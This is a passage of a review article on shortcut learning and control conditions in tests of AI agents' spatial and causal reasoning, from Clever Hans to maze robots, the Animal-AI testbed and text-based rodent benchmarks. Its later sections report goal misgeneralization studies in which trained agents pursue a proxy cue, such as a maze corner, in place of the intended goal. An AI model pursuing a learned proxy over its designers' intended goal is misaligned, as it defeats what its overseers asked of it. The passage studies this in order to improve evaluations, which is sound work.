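# Controls for Shortcut Learning in Tests of Spatial and Causal Reasoning by AI Agents

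## Shortcuts, cues and controls

Shortcut learning occurs when an animal, a pupil or a computer program gets right answers on a test by using a rule that doesn't require the ability the test is meant to measure. This matters for AI agents, programs that choose one action after another in some environment, because researchers often judge them by whether they reach the end of a maze or get a machine to work. An agent can succeed at these tasks without understanding the maze's layout or the machine's mechanism. To find out whether it does understand, researchers use controls, which are altered versions of the test on which an agent with that understanding would behave differently from one without it. Psychologists developed much of this method in animal studies, long before AI, and their standard example is the horse Clever Hans.

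### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years teaching his horse Hans to count, calculate, read and name musical notes. Hans answered by tapping a hoof and got bread or carrots for right answers. Since Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, simple fraud looked unlikely. In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, came to look for tricks. One watched von Osten's head, another his right hand, and so on, but they saw no signal. They ruled out tricks and recommended further study. Many people misread this as a finding that the horse could think.

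Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then changed the test conditions rather than just watching more closely. He ran the tests in October and November 1904 and published them in German in 1907. In *Clever Hans*, the English edition, Pfungst (1911) explains that he first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When the questioner could see the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present could see it, he was correct in 8% of 49. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that fatigue or unfamiliar surroundings could not explain the failures.

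Next, Pfungst varied whether Hans could see the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when the questioner stood in view and 6% of 35 when the questioner was certainly out of view. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans strained to look round them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. If Pfungst had counted those doubtful trials as "not seen", Hans would have appeared to answer about half the questions correctly without seeing the questioner. The control would then have been worse than none, because it would have provided false evidence that Hans didn't need visual cues.

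Pfungst eventually spotted the signal. Without knowing it, questioners bent forward very slightly after asking, to watch the hoof, and jerked their heads up a little when Hans reached the right number of taps. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials had the same result. Pfungst had now shown that Hans failed without the signal, and that the signal alone determined his response even when it conflicted with the correct answer.

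Von Osten kept exhibiting the horse, and spectators who now knew what to look for still said they had seen nothing. Animal psychologists, however, learned to design experiments that guard against cueing. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* (Schmidjell, Range and colleagues, 2012) describes apparatus that other researchers built to limit contact between animal and experimenter. In *Vocal usage learning and vocal comprehension learning in harbor seals* (2024), the experimenter listened to white noise over headphones and so could not know which sound a loudspeaker had played to the seal. But Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many animal studies still passed peer review without proper controls for cueing.

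### Defining the terms

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term "shortcut" in machine learning. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. Testing on more pictures of the same kind can't show which rule the network has learned, because all three give the same answers on them. A simple network learns position, and its accuracy drops to chance when the shapes appear elsewhere.

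A cue is the feature of the task that a shortcut relies on, such as position for the network or the jerk of the head for Hans. Cues can be hard to anticipate. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that ran a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be telling subtly different wall colours apart, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

A control condition is a version of the test that differs from the original in one respect, chosen so that rival explanations predict different results. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, gives an example from research on babies. In 2007 psychologists showed infants a puppet struggling up a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down, and the infants mostly reached for the helper afterwards. One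 possible explanation was that they recognised kindness. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, and only in the helping scene. They ran three versions, with bouncing after the help, after the hindrance, or after both. If infants like helpers, the bouncing should make no difference. Instead, their choices followed the bouncing, and split evenly when both scenes had it. The first group replied in 2015 that the remade scenes had hidden the climber's purpose, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that this sort of exchange, routine in psychology, is rare in the evaluation of AI.

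A shortcut is not always the right explanation. Geirhos and colleagues propose that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result, a rule they adapt from an old maxim of animal psychology. They add that neural networks can certainly acquire high-level abilities. Under this rule, anyone who claims that a system has such an ability must provide the evidence, but the possibility remains open.

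### What the tests are after

Identifying what a shortcut leaves out requires a definition of reasoning. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) define it as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles or by inference in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people. They would not normally count automatic pattern matching as reasoning. They list spatial and causal knowledge as parts of common sense, and describe spatial memory as keeping track of the positions, orientations and movements of objects.

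In tests of agents, spatial reasoning means using knowledge of where things are and how places connect to work out something new, such as a route around a new obstacle. Causal reasoning means working out which actions or objects produce an outcome, well enough to predict what happens when one of them changes. Suppose a lamp lights when someone pulls the left lever, but the right lever also moves in every demonstration. An agent that always pulls both levers will always light the lamp, so researchers can tell whether it has found the cause only by limiting it to one lever. Researchers often frame the underlying question as whether the agent has a world model, which is an internal representation of an environment's states and of how actions change them.

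In the DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues aim to measure what a system accomplishes while staying neutral about how, but whether a system reasons or matches patterns is surely a question of how. The practical solution is to vary the task until reasoning and pattern matching would produce different behaviour. Burnell and colleagues recommend varying the structure and format of tests because the quirks of a single task can inflate or depress a score.

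### A maze that needs no map

A small maze shows how far a test can mislead. Suppose a five-by-five grid of cells has exactly one route between any two cells and no loops. Astrolog, a website that classifies mazes, calls this kind of maze "perfect". Each opening between neighbouring cells is a link. Two cells need one link, and each further cell adds exactly one more, so there is always one fewer link than there are cells. The 25 cells therefore have 24 links. A Harvard University mathematics worksheet gives the same argument for any network without loops.

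Suppose an agent in this maze always keeps its right hand on the wall. It turns right where it can, otherwise goes straight, otherwise turns left, and turns round at a dead end. A full circuit back to its starting point takes it through every cell and along each link once in each direction, which makes 2 × 24 = 48 moves. The agent therefore reaches the goal within 48 moves, wherever the goal is. It has no map or memory, and it doesn't need to know where the goal is as long as it can tell when it has arrived. A test that allows 50 moves and records only whether agents reach the goal would give this agent a score of 100%.

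A tighter step limit will often catch a wall follower. Suppose the start and the goal are dead ends in opposite corners, and the shortest route between them is 8 moves long. The other 16 links then lie in side branches, and the follower walks in and out of every branch on the side of the hand it uses. If 8 of those links lie on each side of the route, it needs 8 + (2 × 8) = 24 moves with either hand. A limit of 12 moves stops it and leaves an agent with a map four moves to spare. But if all the branches lie on the left, the right-hand rule follows the shortest route and no step limit can separate the two agents (the left-hand rule would need 40 moves), so one maze is not enough. The limit is also fair only to an agent that has had some chance to learn the layout, from a plan or from earlier runs, because even an agent that maps mazes very well will enter dead ends the first time through.

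This happened with real machines in the late 1970s, when the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a maze contest for robot mice. The magazine's *The amazing micromice* (1979) reports that the organisers wanted a "thinking mouse" that would learn from its mistakes, but a loophole in the rules let in mice with no intelligence. Moonlight Flash, which simply followed the right-hand wall, won the $1000 grand prize. IEEE Spectrum's *The battle of the wall huggers* (1979) gives the distances: 8 metres by the shortest route, 15.83 along the right-hand wall and 30.05 along the left. Moonlight Flash learned nothing from one run to the next, and its three runs took 30.04, 30.62 and 29.78 seconds. Two slower mice from the same team explored the maze on their first run and took the shortest route on their second and third. The prize was for speed, but comparing first runs with later ones could have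 identified the mice that learned.

Loops catch wall followers more reliably. With one link added to the 5×5 maze, making 25, the walls can be arranged so that the eight cells around the centre form a ring, with the goal in the middle and one opening into it. The walls around the goal are then disconnected from all the others. An agent that starts outside the ring and keeps a hand on the wall will go round the ring, return to its starting point after 40 moves, and repeat the same route for ever without reaching the goal. The organisers of the first European contests used this design. *On Micromice and the First European Micromouse Competition* (Caplinger, 1980) calls the ring a moat and reports that it kept wall followers from the goal. In the London finals only one mouse reached the centre, once, and only after some human handling. The UK Micromouse rules of 2009 instead give wall followers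 a separate class, with walls arranged so that following the left one leads to the centre.

Moving the goal does not stop a wall follower from reaching it in a maze without loops, because the follower visits every cell anyway. A tester can detect the follower from its route, but not from success alone. For example, if the agent is shown that the goal is now in a dead end two moves from the start, just past a junction with one other exit, an agent with a map gets there in 2 moves. A follower that keeps to the wrong wall sets off as before and takes 46. An agent that had only memorised a series of turns, or that always headed for one corner, would not reach the new goal.

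### The families of control

Researchers have many names for their controls, but most of them fall into eight types, each designed to test a particular rival explanation.

A blind baseline is the score a system gets when testers withhold the input it ought to reason from, such as the picture of the maze. It tests whether the wording of the questions, or the frequency of certain answers, is enough to score well. Geirhos and colleagues mention researchers who asked a model questions about a film without showing it the film. A heuristic agent is a simple hand-written program, such as the wall follower, that takes the full test. Its score shows how well a program can do on the test without reasoning, which addresses the objection that the task was easy.

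Testers who suspect a particular cue can use cue removal, which means changing the test so that the cue no longer predicts the right answer, for example by putting stars and moons in random positions. If the score does not drop, that cue was not the explanation, though another may be. A matched pair is two test items that are identical except for the feature under study, like the hill scenes with and without bouncing. This rules out other differences between the items, such as length or general difficulty, as the cause of the difference in results.

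A counterfactual test changes one fact about the task, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether behaviour changes as it should. If the tester closes one opening on the shortest route, an agent that uses the layout should take the best remaining route. This distinguishes using the layout from habit, because an agent that repeats a stored sequence of successful moves will walk into the new wall.

Changing the format means presenting the same problem in another form, such as showing a maze once as a picture and once as lines of text. This helps check whether a score reflects skill, or lack of skill, with one kind of input. It can also reveal cues that the format itself introduced. Mitchell describes puzzles made of coloured grids that testers convert to numbers for AI models, with each number standing for a colour. A solver given the numbers can look for arithmetical patterns that a person looking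 at the colours would never see.

A transfer test measures whether something learned in one setting helps in another that has the same structure but looks different. It is used to check whether the agent has learned only the particular rooms, colours or objects it was trained on. Testers also need to compare the agent with one that starts fresh in the second setting, since the new task may simply be easier.

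The last family of controls examines the network's internals instead of its behaviour. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact, such as the agent's current position, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new cases and does better than a probe of the raw input, the network has made that fact easier to read, which counts against the view that it only links inputs to actions. The network may still not use the fact. Researchers test this with intervention on activations, in which they edit the internal activity, for example to encode a different position, and check whether the agent then moves as it would from there. Pfungst similarly manipulated a cue, though an external one, when he stayed bent over until the count reached 20.

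## Animal-AI: tests taken from animal psychology

Animals can't report how they solved a task, so comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, have to infer the method from behaviour. Over the past century they have developed apparatus and procedures for doing this. Some AI researchers have borrowed the procedures because an agent that learned by trial and error can't report its method either.

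Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, list three principles behind experiments in animal psychology. The animal must already have the basic functions needed to attempt the task, such as moving about and wanting food. Success must require the ability under study. The experimenter must remove or control for cues, such as a smell in a maze. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, add two common precautions. Psychologists test the same skill in several set-ups, in case the animal has learned a series of movements that happens to work, and they often record only its first attempt in each set-up.

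AI researchers have usually done the opposite, training an agent on many versions of a task and then testing it on more of the same. Beyret and colleagues showed the problem in a small experiment, training one agent on randomised 2×2 mazes and another in arenas with randomly placed walls. The maze-trained agent solved 99% of new 2×2 mazes, and the other solved 64%. Their success rates were 78% and 70% on 3×3 mazes, and 41% and 39% on a circular maze. Most of the maze-trained agent's skill was evidently specific to one kind of maze.

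### The arena and its hidden tests

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated square arena with realistic physics. The agent is a ball that can move forwards and backwards and turn, and it sees the arena from its own position. It gains points by touching green or yellow spheres, which represent food, and loses points as time passes. Testers can add walls, ramps, tunnels, transparent barriers, pushable blocks, and red zones that end the attempt with a penalty.

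The Animal-AI Testbed has 300 tasks in this arena, each with three variants, for a total of 900 tests divided into ten levels. Level 1 only requires the agent to fetch food in the open. Levels 2 to 9 add choices between rewards (2), obstacles (3), penalties to avoid (4), food that the agent must find by elimination (5), familiar tasks with new colours or shapes (6), periods of darkness (7), food that moves out of sight (8) and comparisons of quantity (9). Level 10 requires the agent to use objects as tools. The agent passes a test if it finishes with enough points.

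The tests were used in a 2019 competition in which 60 teams worked on their agents for four months. Teams could build any training arena from the same objects, but the organisers kept the tests secret and told them only how many their agents had passed. This stopped teams from training on the tests. An agent could still pass many of them with a general rule that happens to work, such as "go to the green thing", so each task has to be designed to make such rules fail.

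### A detour and a trap

In a detour task, the tester puts food behind a barrier, which may be transparent, and starts the agent on the other side. If the agent heads straight for the food, it hits the barrier, and if it keeps pushing, it runs out of time. To succeed, it must turn away from the food, go round the end of the barrier and turn back. In another version, the food is inside a transparent cylinder that lies across the agent's path and is open only at the ends. Both versions are designed to make an agent fail if it only heads straight for visible food.

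The project's website, Animal-AI Olympics, reports that the best agent in 2019 passed 12 of 36 detour tests and that the top ten teams averaged 12%. On the nine cylinder tests, some of which used opaque cylinders, the best score was 7 and the top ten teams averaged 48%.

An agent can pass a single detour test by following a simple rule instead of planning a route. If it pushes towards the food and slides along whatever is in the way, it will get round a short, straight wall. It would get stuck in a corner, so testers need barriers of several shapes.

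*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a causal reasoning test based on the trap tube, an apparatus in which an animal can lose its food by moving it the wrong way. A piece of food lies near a red zone, with a block on each side that the agent can push. Only pushing the right-hand block knocks the food into the red zone, where the agent can't touch it without ending the attempt. The agent therefore needs to predict where each push will send the food before choosing a block.

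The task is designed so that the rule "push the nearest thing into the food" works only if the nearest block happens to be the safe one. An agent that always goes left would still pass, so a tester should also use the mirror image. Even then, an agent that can push blocks but chooses between them at random will be right about half the time, so a single pass is weak evidence. Few agents reached that level. The best passed 10 of the 90 tool-use tests, and the top ten teams averaged 2%.

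### What simple programs score

Crosby and colleagues wrote a heuristic agent for the testbed that adds up the colours in the left and right halves of its view, then steers towards food and away from penalties. It doesn't learn or plan. The table compares it with the teams whose agents passed more tests overall.

| Category | Hand-written program | Average of better teams | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
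| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Detours, including cylinders | 0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Finding food by elimination | 0% | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Food that moves out of sight | 0% | 8.0% | 25.6% |
| Support and gravity | 40.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Comparing quantities | 41.1% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |

The program failed every detour test, so agents that passed some must have been doing more than steering by colour. The quantity tests are much less informative. The program scored 40% on them, probably because the side with more food usually shows more food-coloured pixels, so a team's score of 40% is not evidence that its agent has any grasp of number.

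A random agent provides a lower reference score. Guessing between two doors succeeds half the time, but the equivalent figure is hard to calculate for an agent that chooses among nine actions at every step, so Voudouris and colleagues measured it by running an agent that acts at random. They also ran a newer hand-written program and two learning algorithms, PPO and Dreamer-v3, which they trained for 25 million steps on the testbed's tasks, by then public. If these four had entered the 2019 competition, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th, the hand-written program 27th, the random agent 60th and PPO 61st out of 64.

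Dreamer-v3 learns a model of its environment and had practised on one variant of every task, yet it finished only two places above a hand-written program. The program was also competitive on the level 7 tests, which take place in the dark and which the designers call "Internal Modelling". An agent can evidently pass many of these tests without much of an internal model.

### Children, trained agents and language models

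Human scores address a separate concern, that the tests are too hard or too awkward to play. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compares 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents from the 2019 competition. The researchers randomly chose four tasks from each level, 40 in all, and turned them into an online game. They excluded children and agents that failed at least half of the level 1 tasks, and gave the children twice as long as the agents because the children had to learn the controls.

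On average the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well at levels 1 and 2, but the children did significantly better at every later level. No agent reached the average pass mark at levels 3, 6, 8, 9 or 10, which cover obstacles, changed appearances, hidden food, quantities and tools. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so none was impossible for a human.

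Some of the failures suggest particular shortcuts. The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, drove into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food behind it, as they would if they were following a rule of heading straight for food. Changing the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling in a simple food-fetching task also greatly changed the agents' scores, although the colours were unrelated to where the food was.

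Trrrrr also did well when it faced the point of a Y-shaped fence with the food inside, but badly when it started inside the fence with the food at the point. The researchers suspect a shortcut. The agent may have been pushing forward and sliding along the fence, which would carry it round from the outside but trap it in the corner from the inside. With so few runs, this is only a guess, and analysing the agent's path would be a better test.

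The agents' successes need the same scrutiny. Trrrrr and ironbar beat the average child on some of the tests in the dark, but they received their speed as numbers, while the children had to read it from a display. The study has other weaknesses. The children played at home without an investigator present, and experience with video games explained differences between them better than age did. The researchers also didn't know how the teams had trained their agents.

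Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that accept images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At each turn, the model saw a picture of the arena and wrote a short script, for example to turn 90 degrees or go forward ten units. Each model tried each task three times. The models passed some tasks at levels 1 and 2 but few after that, and scored close to zero at the later levels. They never did better than the ten best agents from 2019, and the children did better than them overall. Adding a worked example to the prompt made no consistent difference on the first three levels.

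It is hard to tell how much of this was a failure of reasoning. The models got a new picture only after a script had finished, so a model could turn all the way round without seeing food at its side. They often narrowly missed the food and had to aim again. To save money, Mecattaf and colleagues also allowed them only 30 scripts per attempt, a limit that neither the children nor the trained agents faced.

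These results come from agents from 2019 and language models from 2024, so they are not a guide to what current systems can do. More recent comparisons have tended to use far more experiments or much simpler worlds. *CogGym* (2026) collects 258 experiments on human common sense from 100 papers and compares the answers of 50 language models with people's. On text experiments, the best model's answers account for 59% of the variation in human answers, while the answers of one half of the human participants account for 93% of the variation in the other half's. Larger and newer models match people more closely. However, a model could give human-like answers by a different method from the one people use.

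### Rodent experiments in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine classic rodent experiments into small worlds drawn with text characters. They include the Morris water maze, in which a rodent has to find a hidden platform in a pool, and the radial arm maze, in which it has to collect food from several arms without revisiting any. Every task has the same instructions, which list the possible moves but not the goal, so the model has to discover the goal from rewards. The model can also keep up to 500 characters of notes.

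A random agent succeeded in 38.0% of trials on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 86.7%, and Bugaud's reference figure for rodents is 78.9%. The model thus appears to outperform the rodents by about eight points.

That lead looks fragile, because Bugaud found that changing the interface could move a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from well below the random agent to well above it. Its success rate was 57.0% when the prompt included only the latest observation and action, and 26.7% when it included the last ten. It was 51.9% when the model chose four actions at a time and 20.0% when it chose sixteen.

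Some of that spread is noise, because Bugaud ran only 15 trials per task for each setting. The default settings alone produced 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7% in separate runs. Stronger models may also be less sensitive to the interface. But when one model's scores can range over 37 points, a gap of eight points between a model and a rodent is weak evidence that their abilities differ. Bugaud accepts that the scores measure a model together with its interface.

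Other choices also affect the comparison. Bugaud drew each world in three ways and, for each task, counted the model's best result among the three views. Using only the standard view lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, possibly below the rodents. The rodent figures are rough estimates from published learning curves. They describe animals at the end of training, often after five or more sessions, and Bugaud never tested a rodent on an equivalent of the text version.

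Translating the tasks into text also changed what some of them measure. In the water maze, a rat has to remember the location of a platform it can't see. In the text version, the platform appears on the map as a symbol, so a simple path-finding program that recognises the symbol succeeds every time. Removing the symbol would be an obvious control.

Comparisons between models under the same interface are more reliable. In the radial arm maze, no open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) succeeded in more than 10% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every trial with the same notes and instructions. The interface therefore doesn't make the task impossible, and the weaker models' failure must be at least partly due to the models themselves.

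### Losing to a random walk

Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, uses a random agent as a baseline for language models in mazes they can't see. The model knows the size of the grid and where it starts, but it learns about the walls only by trying to move and reading a line of text about what happened. It has to find a key, open a treasure chest and leave by the exit within a limited number of steps. Some mazes have rivers that carry the model along or pits that send it elsewhere.

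On one set of 3×3 mazes, an agent choosing directions at random succeeded within 70 steps in 24.3% of attempts. A small Gemini 3.1 model managed 79% and GPT-5 Mini 65%, so they were clearly making some use of what they had read. MiniMax M2.7 scored 28%, which might have looked like a weak ability to map a maze if Potapov hadn't reported the random score. GPT-4o Mini scored 11% and did worse than the random agent on all seven sets of mazes. One possible reason is that a model can keep repeating a useless move, while a random agent eventually tries something else.

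None of these four models beat the random walk's 3.2% on 5×4 mazes with rivers and pits. Larger models did much better in a few runs, with about 30% for GPT-5.5 and 40% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Potapov had them write notes before each move, they reached 60% and 70%.

Potapov concludes that the models don't build this information internally from the plain history of moves. The improvement is consistent with this conclusion, but writing notes also gives a model more room to reason before it acts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The random walk is also a weak baseline, and Potapov did not run a wall follower, which might have been a stronger one. Potapov says that the models fall far short of people but gives no human scores for these mazes.

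### Morgan's canon

When a test result has both a simple and a sophisticated explanation, many animal psychologists follow Morgan's canon, a maxim that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out in the 1890s. It holds that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it. The maxim guards against mistakes like the one people made about Clever Hans. Geirhos and colleagues adapted the canon for machine learning.

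Critics object that the canon is biased against the animal. Denying an ability that an animal has is as much a mistake as crediting it with one it lacks, but when explanations with and without the ability fit the results equally well, the canon always favours the one without it. Such ties are easy to produce, because a determined sceptic can usually devise a set of simple rules that fits any finite set of results. A long list of special rules, though, is not obviously simpler than supposing that the animal understands the task.

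A related complaint is that researchers hold animals to a standard that people don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this exaggeration of human abilities "anthropofabulation". *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* gives two examples. Children don't reliably bend a piece of wire into a hook, as one crow did, until they are 8 to 10, although it was tempting to assume that any child could. In a control for the trap tube, experimenters put the trap on top of the tube, where food can't fall into it. An animal that understands the trap should stop avoiding it, but some adult humans keep avoiding it, though they surely know that things don't fall upwards.

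The children's results in Animal-AI show the same danger. They did poorly on two level 10 tasks that require dragging food out of a red zone with a hook. Infants can pull in an object with a string before their first birthday, so the problem is probably the game, which has no "pull" action and shows only part of the hook at a time. If only AI agents had taken the test, researchers could easily have mistaken their failure for a lack of causal understanding.

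Supporters of the canon can partly answer this criticism by giving people the same tests and controls. It also helps to state the simple rule and work out its predictions before the test. If an agent keeps driving into a transparent barrier, we don't need the canon to interpret the result, because the simple rule, unlike an understanding of barriers, predicts that behaviour.

But the critics are right to urge caution about failures too. When the language models of 2024 failed in the arena, a clumsy control interface was at least as simple an explanation as a lack of common sense. Researchers who require testers to rule out shortcuts before crediting a model with an ability should also require them to rule out problems with the interface before concluding that the model lacks it.

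## Maze agents that learned a cue in place of the goal

The Animal-AI researchers could only guess which shortcuts the agents had learned. Researchers can study shortcuts more directly by planting a cue during training and then moving it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward.

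### Cheese in the corner

The agent is a mouse in a maze, seen from above, and it earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The original game puts the cheese in a random place. For training, Langosco and colleagues always put it in the upper right corner, an idea that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces to a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes, then tested it with the cheese in random places.

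The agent could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders about. Both kinds of agent would collect little cheese, so a tester has to look at where they go to tell them apart.

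The training score could not have revealed the problem. These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads from the start to the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, an agent looking for cheese and an agent heading for the corner take the same route and earn the same reward in every maze. Testing them on more mazes of this kind or studying their routes would not distinguish them. The reward was correct, since agents earned it only for reaching the cheese, but nothing in training favoured one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues expect agents in this position to learn whichever goal is easier to learn, and a fixed corner may well be easier than a small object the agent has to recognise.

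They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in that corner, varying the region's width from 1 to 16 cells. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the agent trained with a 5×5 region. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Because the cheese was never on the route to the corner in these runs, the agent must have learned something about cheese as well as the corner. Agents trained with regions one or two cells wide did not go after cheese outside the upper right area.

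Mini and colleagues could partly predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for distant cheese. Straight-line distance helped predict its choice even after they accounted for the number of steps, which is odd for an agent that plans routes, since cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away. They suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. They could also redirect the agent, though not reliably, by editing internal activity that tracked the cheese.

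### What moving the cheese shows

Moving the cheese is a form of cue removal, because the corner no longer predicts the reward. If the agent still goes to the corner, it was not simply looking for cheese. But the result doesn't identify exactly which rule the agent is following, as a second experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows.

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the coin was moved, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The agent could have learned to go right or to go to the wall, and moving the coin can't distinguish between these rules. A further test therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, which favours "go right". The coin had a slight effect, since the agent missed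 it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

Langosco and colleagues could run the second test only because they had thought of the wall as a possible cue. Testers also have to anticipate cues in the goal's appearance. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Which object the agent chooses is more informative than whether it reaches one. In a smaller version of this maze, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that even an agent moving at random usually reaches a goal object before time runs out.

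Testers can vary the candidate cues more systematically. The mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use three colours and four shapes, giving twelve possible objects, and some mazes also contain a distractor that has no effect on the reward. Testers can therefore set many combinations of colour and shape against each other, but they can't detect reliance on a feature that never varies.

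Researchers can also ask a language model to suggest more candidate cues. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), a model given a description of a cheese maze produced warnings that the agent might learn a fixed cheese location or be confused by fake cheeses. The list is sensible, but researchers already knew about fixed locations, and any cue missing from the list would still go untested. The two known goals don't fully explain even the cheese agent's behaviour, since Mini and colleagues found mazes in which it went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

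Once researchers know the cue, fixing the training can take only a small change. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

### Habits that an agent creates for itself

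The corner was a cue because the experimenters had put the cheese there. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, show that an agent's own behaviour can also create a misleading cue. They imagine an office robot that fetches coffee along a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. Because it enters the printer room only to make copies, it comes to treat being there as a sign that it was asked for copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy.

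This is called policy confounding. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a confounder is something that makes two things occur together although neither causes the other. Here the policy is the confounder, because once the agent settles on a route, its location becomes linked to facts it would otherwise have to remember. The link breaks when something pushes the agent off the route.

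The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent always sees its own location, but it sees a green or purple signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour. It then has to travel right and choose between a green goal and a purple goal. The goal that matches the signal earns +1, the other earns −1, and each step carries a small penalty.

At first the agent tries many routes, and its location says nothing about the signal. Then it settles on the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. From the second step onwards, it no longer needs the memory. If it is on the upper route the signal must have been green, so "on the upper route, go to the green goal" always works. In the notation of causal inference, the reward at the green goal is

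R(green goal) = +1, but R(do(green goal)) = ±1.

The first expression describes the agent arriving by its usual route. In the second, "do" means that someone has placed the agent there regardless of the signal, so it may be at the wrong goal.

For the test, Suau and colleagues added ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower routes. If the signal is green, the agent goes up, slips, and ends up on the lower route. It could have taken that route after a green signal during training, but once it settled into its habits, it took it only after a purple one. An agent that relies on location now goes to the purple goal and loses a point, while one that remembers the signal can still reach the green goal.

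Agents trained with PPO, one of the learning algorithms used in the Animal-AI comparison, failed this test. Their scores on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they settled on their preferred routes. Their scores on the normal maze did not indicate this decline.

A low score on ice could have had another cause, such as confusion about slipping, so Suau and colleagues ran a counterfactual test. They gave the network the same history twice, changing only the colour of the signal, and measured how much its choice of action changed. Near the goals, the colour made almost no difference before training and a large difference after 10,000 steps. By 100,000 steps, the agents had stopped using the signal near the goals, but its effect at the start of the maze had grown stronger.

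More varied experience can prevent this. DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored experiences, handled the ice well when it kept the last 100,000 experiences but got worse when it kept only 10,000, nearly all of them from its most recent behavior. PPO also kept its performance on the ice when random actions replaced 20% of its choices during training. But adding randomness did not work in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must collect a key before opening a door.

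### The 2025 follow-up

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, examined what the training algorithm reinforces. The algorithm can weight each action by Q, the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, or by the advantage, A = Q − V, where V is the average value of being in that situation.

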